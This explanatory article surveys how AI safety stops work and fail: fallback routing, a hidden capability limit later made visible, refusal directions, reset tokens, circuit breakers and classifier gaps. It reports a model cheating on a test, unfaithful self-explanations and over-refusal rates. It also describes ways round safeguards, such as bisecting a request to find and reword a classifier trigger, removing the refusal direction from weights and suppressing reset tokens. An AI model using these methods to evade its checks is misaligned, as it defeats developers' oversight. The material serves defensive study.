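OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) had already announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In OpenAI's tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better.

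This is fallback in a broader sense than Anthropic's. The system switches models because the user's choice seems unsuitable for the moment, not because the request seems too dangerous for a capable model. It switches to a model that OpenAI expects to respond with more care.

Users discovered the router on 27 September, according to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an account on a personal website. Some traced their messages to a model labelled `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which The Decoder describes as a stricter variant. Many complaints came from people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users.

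Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the test in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). The router judged each message separately, and any switch was temporary. The router covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider class than acute distress. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

But users will only ask about a switch if they suspect one. Someone who didn't know about the router might conclude that a familiar model's replies had become less warm. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

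| System | Second model | How long the switch lasts | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's applications | A less capable one | Until the user switches back | A notice and a label |
| Anthropic's API, with fallback on | A less capable one | About an hour | The application has to show it |
| Codex, February 2026 | A less capable one | Until the account regains access | At first, mainly from logs |
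| ChatGPT, September 2025 | One that OpenAI considers more careful | One message at a time | By asking |

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

All these systems replace one model with another. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, also had a safeguard that kept the same model but made its answers worse.

The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or building the systems that train them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation and promised to tell users about every fallback, but didn't mention this fourth safeguard. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, a 319-page safety document published the same day, but users would not learn when it was applied to them.

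The original passage, which Willison quoted at length, named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights that change how the model behaves.

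With any of these, the user would get an answer under Fable's name with no sign that anything had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase distress by Anthropic's measures.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could speed up work on powerful models at other companies that lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban has little effect on the companies most willing to break it.

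In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that open-model researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees immediately objected to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies.

By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason when a request was blocked.

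### The argument that hidden limits can be narrower

Anthropic explained why it originally chose a hidden safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, a hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false alarms.

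The argument about probing is that an attacker learns from every visible fallback that a request was flagged. If one paragraph in a 16-paragraph request triggers the classifier, the attacker can find it in four tries by halving the text each time, then reword it until the request gets through. To resist this, the classifier also has to flag the reworded versions, which many harmless requests resemble. With a hidden limit, the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out whether it is worse than it should be.

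Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. If a visible safeguard had to be ten times as broad, 3,000 requests in a million would go to a weaker model. The factor of ten is invented because Anthropic's statement didn't give one, but the company warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

The argument applies less well to the companies Anthropic was most worried about. A serious competitor knows how to test models, and could give Fable the same training problem many times, run the resulting code and compare it with code from another model. Competitors could also learn from the system card what to look for. A small company with one bug to fix is much less able to run such a test, so the hidden limit may have been most likely to fool people Anthropic had no reason to stop.

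### The argument that users can't rely on such a tool

Jonathon Ready raised the practical objection on the day of the launch, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He runs a small travel application and trains his own models to match and rank search results. If Fable gave him bad advice about one of them, he couldn't tell whether Fable was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden limit had taken effect. Depending on the cause, he might rewrite the question, give up on the approach or use another model.

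The unclear boundary of the forbidden class made this worse. Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no exact definition, and Ready pointed out that small companies now routinely adapt models that were at the frontier five years ago. His own work was probably outside the class, but he couldn't confirm it.

The small share of affected traffic doesn't answer this objection. Suppose that 20,000 of a million requests involve machine learning and that the safeguard weakens 300 of them. Then 98.5% of the machine-learning requests get Fable's full effort, but the people behind all 20,000 have a reason to doubt the answer. (Ready took the 0.03% to be a share of developers. It was a share of traffic, and the share of developers who met the limit at least once could have been higher.)

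Hidden limits also make false alarms hard to correct. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its classifiers, but nobody can report a block they don't know about. The claim of very few false alarms therefore depended on Anthropic's own measurements.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, also objected on principle. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to its user is misaligned, whatever the reason. He considered the visible cyber and biology classifiers frustrating but legitimate, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too. Anthropic adopted one two days later.

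The argument for visibility is stronger. A user who can see that a fallback model replied still has an answer from a good model and can decide whether to trust it, rephrase the question or go elsewhere, whereas a user who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it. Secrecy helped only if determined competitors failed to notice, and Anthropic never demonstrated that they would.

Making the fallback visible left open the question of whether the restriction should exist. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which he said would concentrate power and still advance the frontier. His objection applies equally to an open fallback. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category, and Lambert wrote that the change didn't fully repair the broken trust.

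Anthropic kept the category, which now covers a narrow set of tasks, including systems for training across many machines and low-level code for certain unusual chips. By September 2026 the company listed it among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates. Anthropic's help pages don't give the rates, but the ranking suggests that a visible classifier could be fairly precise too after a few months of work.

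## Building the stop into the model itself

A developer can also train the model that writes the reply to stop itself, for instance by producing a special token that makes the server discard the text so far. Most of these designs still rely on software to carry out part of the stop, so they fall between a trained refusal, which is only text, and a hard override. The strength of the stop matters most when an attacker has already got the model to begin a harmful reply.

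### How refusal works inside a model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in 13 open chat models. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a direction, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. Adding *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests. If *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1 and *x* is the list of activations, the removal is

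*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

If *x* has only two activations, (5, 5), and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8), then *r̂* · *x* is 7 and *x*′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r̂*.

Anyone who has the model's weights can make this removal permanent by editing them. On 159 harmful requests, the edit raised Qwen 7B's compliance from 7.0% to 79.2%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests when it had its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Anyone running the model can delete that prompt.

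A single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to questions with missing information. Their directions differed, and a few were almost at right angles to each other. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the refusal was worded. A developer who wants to increase refusals of harmful requests alone therefore needs a separate way to decide when to add the direction.

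Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the sign of harm in the activations. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports, from tests on eight models, that further training can do the same.

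A refusal can also come late. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model spelled out the word and began to give instructions before it refused. Mid-sentence, the internal features that promote coherent, grammatical text outweighed those that promote refusal, so the model refused only when it began the next sentence. A classifier stop can end a reply between any two tokens. The researchers examined this delay in one jailbreak of one model, so it isn't clear how often grammar delays a refusal.

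### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put the decision to refuse into the first token of the reply. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples in which every refusal began with a new "refuse" token and every answer with a "respond" token. When the model is in use, software inserts the refuse token if its probability exceeds a threshold *T*.

One of their examples asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". H. G. Wells wrote it, and the researchers count correcting a false assumption as a kind of refusal. Suppose the refuse token has a probability of 0.3 (the probability and thresholds here are invented):

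1. With *T* = 0.1, the software inserts the refuse token. The model continues from it and explains that Wells wrote the book, which came out in 1897.
2. With *T* = 0.5, the reply starts with the respond token, and the model states that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

The override controls only the first token, and the model writes the rest. A judge model classified 29 of 1,048 replies that began with the refuse token as answers, and 46 of 323 that began with the respond token as refusals. The model writing the replies chose these tokens itself, without a threshold, so mismatches may be more common when software forces the choice.

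Training with the tokens raised the F1 score for refusing the right questions from 91.8 to 94.0 before anyone adjusted a threshold. The share of acceptable questions refused fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold for two of these tokens raised the refusal rates for the matching kinds of question from about 85% to 90% and 94%, and barely changed the share of acceptable questions refused. Using the same threshold on the single refuse token raised the share of acceptable questions refused to 22.8%.

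Nearly all of this improvement was outside safety. The model refused 99.2% of unsafe requests without the token and 99.5% with it, and the test didn't include jailbreaks. The token also depends only on the request, so it can't respond to harm that appears later in the reply.

### Backtracking

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models at Meta to abandon a bad reply partway through. The model emits a reset token and starts again, and the server discards everything before the token.

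The training examples combine a request *x*, a safe reply *y*⁺ and a harmful reply *y*⁻. The researchers cut the harmful reply short at a point where a guard model already judged it unsafe. Training then minimises

loss = −log *p*(reset, *y*⁺ | *x*, start of *y*⁻) − log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*)

The first term trains the model to reset after a harmful opening, and the second trains it to give the safe reply from the start. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful opening.

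A second stage trained the model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. In some pairs the better reply reset after a harmful opening, and in others the worse reply reset from a safe opening to harmful text. Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts after the first stage, but on 49.9% after the second.

In one test, the request was for a manifesto urging union workers to violence:

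1. The model wrote "Sure,".
2. It emitted the reset token.
3. It wrote a new reply that asked the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. The abandoned text stayed in its context.
4. The server removed "Sure," and the token, and returned the rest.

Here the model reset before it had written anything harmful, so it must have relied on the request. The deletion is a hard override, but it happens only if the model generates the reset token, so an attacker can disable the stop by making that token unlikely.

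| Test on Llama 3 8B | Unsafe replies without backtracking | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,033 harmful prompts, no attack | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| The same attack, also designed to suppress the reset token | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| Automatically rewritten jailbreak prompts | 84.0% | 37.0% |

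Backtracking works best when the attacker supplies the opening of the response, which is the situation it was trained for. The model reset on half of the harmful prompts, even though it answered only 5.2% of them unsafely without backtracking, so most resets probably discarded harmless words. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word on these prompts, but resets almost never happened on ordinary requests.

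*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model go back to any point and replace only the harmful part, because starting again is a poor way to fix a small fault in a long answer. At Google, Sel, Keshava and colleagues simplified this method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026). Their model outputs one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete.

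They made their first training examples by inserting harmful passages into good replies, so they knew exactly what the model should delete and how it should continue. Next they let the model write its own replies. A second language model, the critic, judged these, and the model received a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
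| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Writes harmful text and deletes nothing | −1 |

Suppose the model is writing a long program and adds an insulting comment of 12 tokens. It then emits the token for toxic content and the instruction to delete 12 tokens. Software removes the comment, and the model continues the program from the line before it. The application has to hold back at least the last 12 tokens, or the user will see the insult before it disappears. The model's internal state still contains the comment, because nothing rewinds that state.

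This training cut the success rate of attacks that insert harmful text partway through a reply from 68–81%, depending on the model, to 3–7%. For plain harmful requests, the rate fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. The deletions account for most of the improvement on plain requests. Preventing the trained model from emitting the deletion tokens raised the rate from 1% to 18%. An attack designed to suppress the tokens did no better than an ordinary one.

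Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests didn't change. But those tests would hardly show whether the model deletes harmless text about sensitive subjects, so the rate of false alarms is less certain.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model so that its activations become useless for continuing a harmful reply. The method doesn't use a stop token.

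The training uses two collections of text, one harmful and one harmless. For harmful text, it compares the activations *u* of the model in training with the activations *v* of the original model:

harm loss = max(0, *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

For harmful text, the loss is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activations are (3, 4), keeping them gives a loss of 1, and changing them to (4, −3) gives 0. For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the lists, |*u* − *v*|, so training keeps the model as it was. Training begins with all the weight on the loss for harmful text and ends with equal weight on both.

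To show the effect, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B the opening words of a reply with instructions for making methamphetamine:

1. The early layers processed the words almost as before.
2. From the tenth layer on, the activations turned away from those of the original model. This began while the model was still reading the supplied words.
3. Any text the model then generates comes from these disrupted activations and tends to be incoherent, as Sel and colleagues observed in their own tests of the method.

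Nothing external ends the reply and the model keeps producing tokens, so this isn't a hard override in the usual sense. The application receives no stop signal that would distinguish a blocked reply from a malfunction. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects the disruption, ends the reply and tells the user why.

Their results were impressive, but later tests were less favourable. The figures below are attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, and each group trained its own version.

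| Test | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, average of nine attacks and plain requests | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, an attack over several turns | 58.5% | 16.5% |
| Sel and colleagues, harmful text inserted partway through | 81% | 18% |
| Sel and colleagues, plain harmful requests | 27% | 20% |

The last row is the most surprising, since plain requests should be the easiest case. In the 2024 study, circuit breakers reduced compliance with plain requests from 12.4% to 1.2%. The two studies used different requests, and protection in the 2024 study depended heavily on how closely the training examples resembled the harm being tested.

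The false alarm rate varies just as much. In the original study, refusals of ordinary chats rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. When Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers on conversations of several turns, refusals rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. They attribute this to harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as what methamphetamine does to the body, producing activations so close to the harmful ones that the training disrupts both. When they added a third loss that pushes the harmless and harmful activations apart, OR-Bench refusals returned to 8% and the multi-turn attack still succeeded only 16.5% of the time.

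In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), by contrast, models with circuit breakers refused 16.5% of harmless requests, compared with 39.5% for models with ordinary refusal training. Developers can't assume that any of these rates will hold for another model trained with the same method, so they have to measure the model they are using.

### Nudging a reply in progress

*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes SafeNudge, a system that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier scores the activations for each new token. If the score passes a threshold, software inserts a sentence that the user can't see, worded as if the model wrote it, which apologises for an unsafe reply and promises a safe one.

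They trained the classifier on jailbroken replies, ordinary replies, and replies to harmless versions of harmful requests, such as a plan to donate to a charity in place of a plan to steal from one. Suppose an attacker makes the model begin "Sure, here is a" plan for stealing from a charity:

1. The model continues the plan until the score passes the threshold.
2. The software replaces the latest token with the hidden sentence.
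3. It repeats the last few words of the visible reply after that sentence, so that the text will read smoothly.
4. The model continues, perhaps with advice on how charities prevent theft.

The model can't prevent the insertion, but it can ignore the inserted text. With the opening forced in this way, SafeNudge reduced unsafe replies from Llama 3.1 8B from 55.4% to 25.0%. On separate test replies, the classifier had caught 97% of the unsafe ones. If it did as well here, its misses would account for fewer than two of the remaining 25 percentage points. The rest would be replies that the model continued unsafely despite the nudge, and a hard stop would have ended them.

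On a version of the model with its safety training removed, unsafe replies fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. The nudge seems to work by bringing back refusals the model has already learned, so it helps least where training has failed. It also increased the time per token by about a third.

The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) adds the model's own refusal direction to the activations instead of inserting a sentence. This reduced attack success from 93.5% to 5.5% on requests from HarmBench, a public test set. At first, the detector flagged 78% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Adding difficult harmless examples to its training reduced that rate to zero on the test.

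Saglam and Kalogerias intervene earlier still, in the numbers that represent the words of the request. They make small random changes to these numbers, generate a reply for each, and see which changes lower the score from OpenAI's moderation service. They then shift the numbers in the direction that lowers the score, which gives a safer reply, and two such steps are usually enough. The method removed nearly every flagged reply from five models. However, they used the same moderation service to guide the changes and evaluate the results, so a different evaluator might still find harm. The method is also poorly suited to streaming because it generates several replies before showing one.

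### Training for safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training doesn't stop the reply. It aims to make a stop unnecessary by changing what the model writes.

Yuan and colleagues first have a model write example answers with the safety policy in front of it. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the examples, so the model learns to apply rules that it can't see. In the second stage, the model writes its own replies, and each one earns

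reward = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Suitable alternatives count as help. For the request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, some invented scores show what the formula favours:

| Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact currents and wire lengths | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
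| The same, with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

GPT-5, which had this training, withheld the figures. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the two scores. A slightly unsafe reply can score higher than a safe one if the extra detail makes it much more helpful.

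The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that increase comes from the scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

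People who judged pairs of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures were also milder. On biology prompts, 42.7% of the unsafe replies from the older model o3 could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. The comparison between the matched models is better evidence for the method, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training.

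In later work, *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations so that it still declines the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Conversations that the model ends

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer applications. If a user keeps sending abuse after the model has tried several times to change the subject, the model can end the conversation, and the application then accepts no more messages in it. The model can also end a conversation if the user asks. Anthropic instructed it not to end one when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others.

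The model decides when to end a conversation, but the software enforces the decision, so arguing with the model afterwards has no effect. The feature is a weak barrier to dangerous information because the user can immediately open a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic introduced it mainly as a precaution in case the welfare of its models matters, a question on which the company says it is highly uncertain.

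### Compared with an external check

A model with a built-in stop can use the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions and any reasoning hidden from the user, without processing the text a second time. A separate classifier receives only what the system passes to it, but that can include information from outside the conversation that the model usually doesn't have, such as past flags on the account.

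An external check is more independent of the model's errors than a stop built into the model. If a jailbreak leads the model to treat a request as harmless, the model may also fail to emit a reset token. The results for the uncensored model in the SafeNudge study show how much such a method can depend on earlier training. But independence is a matter of degree. Signs of harm can remain in a model's activations after its refusals have failed, so a probe may catch what the model doesn't refuse. Separate text guards aren't fully independent either, since softer wording often got past both the model and its guards in Karne's tests.

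External checks are also easier to update. Developers can change the threshold of a refusal token or the probability of a reset token without training, but they have to train the model to recognize a new kind of harm. Training each model with Sel and colleagues' method took about 800 hours of processor time, and the largest had only nine billion parameters. The developer also has to test the whole model again, since its ordinary answers may have changed. Retraining a separate classifier doesn't change those answers, except for the ones it blocks.

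When someone downloads an open model and runs it themselves, the company's external checks don't apply, but circuit breakers and trained refusals remain part of the model. A careless or inexperienced user will probably leave them in place. Someone determined to remove them can edit the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did to remove the refusal direction.

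## Failures when the check and the rest of the system do not share information

Even when a classifier is right and the stop works, the user can end up with a broken file, an unexplained silence or a misleading test score. Several programs handle each reply, and each has only the information the others pass to it. For example, an output classifier might never receive the request. The table lists six more examples.

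| Problem | Who lacks what | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged text stays in the conversation | The application doesn't know which passage caused the stop | Later turns stop too | Remove or reword the passage, or clear the history |
| A task changes hands halfway | The fallback model lacks the first model's reasoning and unfinished tool calls | The second model may follow a different plan | Put the plan in visible text, and edit a copy of the files |
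| A stop looks like a success | Monitoring doesn't read the stop reason | Empty replies count as answers | Count stops separately or turn them into errors |
| Someone else's text causes a stop | The user doesn't know what else the classifier read | The stop seems to have no cause | Record where each passage came from |
| A check covers one channel | The filter doesn't receive everything the model writes | Related text reaches the user by another route | Check every channel and stop them together |
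| The model explains a stop it didn't make | The model has no record of the classifier's decision | It may invent a reason | Show the recorded category |

### Flagged text that stays in the conversation

Flagged text can also block later turns, because the application resends the whole conversation with each new message and the classifier checks all of it again. After a user pastes in the code of a computer virus, the classifier may block even a harmless request, such as one for a packing list.

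Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the turn that caused the stop, or to clear the history, and warns that the refusals will otherwise continue. The sample program in its guide clears the whole history, which is simple but forces a user who has spent an hour describing a company's network to start again.

A developer can remove one turn and keep the rest of the conversation, but has to know which turn to remove. The stop signal usually gives the policy area but not the location of the offending text. The latest message is a sensible first guess, though the cause may be a file the model opened ten turns earlier.

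An application can avoid some of this guessing by saving a copy of the conversation after each completed reply and returning to the last copy after a stop. The classifier already let that version through, so it will probably do so again.

Sticky routing only postpones the problem. If the user returns after the record of the fallback has expired, the request goes to the first model with the old text still in the conversation, and the classifier may stop that model again.

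### An agent stopped halfway through a file change

A stop is more disruptive when a model is working as an agent, because the agent may already have changed something. In this invented example, a programmer asks Claude Fable 5 to change how a website stores its customers' passwords:

1. In its hidden reasoning, Fable plans two edits. It also works out that the new code must still accept passwords stored in the old format, or existing customers won't be able to log in.
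2. Fable edits the login page to use a new password-checking function. The application saves the edit.
3. Fable writes, "The login page is done. Next I'll add the new function," and starts a tool call to create it.
4. A classifier flags the exchange before the tool call is complete.

The login page now depends on a function that doesn't exist. Without fallback, nobody can log in until someone repairs the site.

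If fallback is enabled for a streamed request, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable. It receives the earlier conversation, including the finished edit, and the two sentences Fable has just written. It doesn't receive the half-written tool call. It also can't read Fable's reasoning, even from earlier turns, because Anthropic's server removes reasoning that the second model can't use.

Opus can find the name of the missing function in the login page, so it will probably write that function. But it may miss the requirement that the function accept old passwords. The finished code could then pass a test with a new account and still lock out every existing customer.

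The application also has to prepare the conversation for the next turn. Anthropic tells developers to keep the marker that shows where the second model took over, and to drop the first model's reasoning and any unfinished call to a tool that the application runs. If the application sends back reasoning from both models without the marker, the server rejects the request.

One fix is to have the agent write a short plan in its visible reply, since the second model receives that text. A list of the intended edits and anything they must not break gives Opus the information it needs. Asking for a running log of the model's reasoning is more likely to cause another stop, because it can trigger the `reasoning_extraction` classifier, which has no recommended fallback.

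The programmer can also have the agent work on a copy of the website. Software replaces the original with the copy only after all the edits are finished and the tests pass, including a test with an old account. If the agent is stopped before then, the old site keeps running, whichever model was working.

Recovery code can also lose information. If a connection fails and the application resends the request without its fallback setting, the next classifier stop ends the task. Anthropic warns that such code often handles the requests that most need a fallback. It also advises developers to set a retry limit for each request, because an agent and its helpers can encounter several stops in one turn.

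Mid-task handoffs are common in some kinds of technical work. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that safety refusals caused a switch to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

### Empty replies that count as successes

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a response, the call still returns as successful. This misled Caura.ai, which runs PeerRank, a test in which AI models grade each other's answers. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) describes a run in which the company's software reported that all 110 calls to Fable 5 had succeeded, although four replies contained no words.

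Caura.ai sent the four questions again and this time kept the stop reason, which was a refusal for all four. The questions were about basic biology, such as how a cell divides and how DNA differs from RNA. Fable answered control questions about chemistry normally. The responses didn't include a category, so Caura.ai couldn't confirm that a biology classifier was responsible.

In the next run of 200 questions, the software labelled six of Fable's replies as blank but still counted them in Fable's average. The other models had scored them about 1 out of 10. Fable came third with 8.35, behind Opus 4.8 with 8.48, although it won a larger share of its head-to-head comparisons than any other model. If the six replies had scored 9 instead of 1, Fable's average would have risen by 6 × 8 / 200 = 0.24, enough for first place. Caura.ai checked the stop reasons only in the earlier run, so some of the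 six blanks may have had another cause.

The UK's AI Security Institute addresses the problem in Inspect, its software for testing models. By default, Inspect still scores a task that ends in a refusal, typically giving it a zero that UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can instead have Inspect report each refusal as an error, though they usually need a second setting to keep the first error from ending the whole test. Willison similarly changed his own software for using Claude so that it raises a special exception when a refusal arrives.

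Treating stops as errors makes them visible, but an application that treats every error as temporary may keep sending the request to the same model. It may then get another stop each time and, in some categories, pay for every attempt.

Refusals are harder to detect in Anthropic's hosted agents. After a refusal stops the agent, its session goes idle, and the field that normally gives the reason may contain `end_turn`, the value for an ordinary finish. A second field may identify the refusal, but it can also be empty. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either one indicates a refusal.

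### Stops caused by text the user did not write

The classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check files, search results, and material from connected services and memory (notes that the application keeps between conversations), according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. When memory causes a stop, the cause is especially hard to find. If a saved note triggers the classifier, opening a new conversation may not help, because the application can add the same note again.

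exe.dev's *Sol cheats* describes a stop of this kind. A programmer was using Claude to examine the results of a test in which models had to restore shuffled lines of code. The reply ended with a notice about forbidden cyber content, although the programmer said that the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The log showed that Claude had just been reading about how another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated by working out the number used to shuffle the lines. That description may have resembled code-breaking closely enough to trigger the classifier, but the notice didn't identify the text, so this explanation is a guess.

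The software that runs an agent also affects how often it refuses. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* compares two programs on the same biology test. Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's own program. The programs give the model different instructions and tools and may lead it to take different steps, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap. The pattern was mostly reversed for Opus 5, so a developer can't assume that the program with fewer refusals for one model will have fewer for another.

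Someone who controls text that a model will read can also cause a stop on purpose.

These stops are easier to investigate if the application records where each passage came from. If the classifier stops an agent after it reads the last two of 40 files, the application can name those two files and offer to continue without them. The provider could help locate the problem more precisely by returning the position of the flagged text, but this would also show attackers which passage to reword.

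### A check that covers one channel and not another

Besides the model's main reply, a chat application may show a title for the conversation, a summary of the model's reasoning or suggestions for the user's next message. If a model writes these and the filter checks only the main reply, forbidden text can still appear in them.

Microsoft's Bing Chat seems to have had this problem in February 2023. The application showed buttons with suggested replies that users could click instead of typing. In screenshots they posted online, one user told the chatbot that a child had been poisoned by eating green potatoes. The application replaced the main reply with a refusal to continue, but the buttons showed messages urging the user not to give up on the child and saying that the poisoning was treatable.

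The model may have written the suggestions to match its original reply, and the filter may have blocked that reply without removing them. This explanation is simpler than the one many readers accepted, that the chatbot was deliberately getting around its filter. Microsoft didn't publish the mechanism, and a few screenshots can't establish it.

In this case, the suggestions were more useful than the refusal, but the same gap could have let through a dangerous instruction in a button's text. To close the gap, the application has to send everything the model writes to the check. It also has to withdraw a reply's suggestions when it withdraws the reply, even if each suggestion looks harmless by itself.

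### Asking the model why it stopped

When a classifier stops a reply, many users will ask the model what went wrong. The model has no record of the classifier's decision unless the application adds one to the conversation, and the application may also have removed the unfinished reply. The model will still generate an answer. It might attribute the stop to a lost connection, a length limit or its own principles, and any of these could sound convincing.

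The closest research concerns how models explain their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the choice but almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples.

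Anthropic's researchers found a similar mismatch in March 2025 when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model said it had carried the one. Its activations showed instead that one part of the network had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

In both studies, the models gave unreliable explanations even of computations that had taken place inside them. A separate classifier makes its decision outside the model, so the model has even less information about it. The model's explanation may still be correct, because it can often guess that a question about viruses triggered the classifier, but the user can't tell whether the model knew or guessed.

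The application should therefore show the category from the stop signal rather than rely on the model's account. It can also add a note to the conversation that a cyber classifier ended the previous reply, so that the model can answer follow-up questions accurately. If the signal doesn't include a category, the application should say that a classifier stopped the reply and that the reason is unknown.

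### How Fable 5's fallbacks confused its evaluators

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, independent evaluators had to decide how to score tasks that the classifiers had stopped. Fallback to Opus 4.8 was on by default in Claude Code but not in the API, so two evaluators could test "Fable 5" on the same questions and measure different systems.

Let *r* be the share of tasks that the classifiers stop, *a* Fable's accuracy on the other tasks and *b* Opus's accuracy on the stopped ones. If each task has a single answer, the possible scores are:

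| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count stops as failures | (1 − *r*)*a* |
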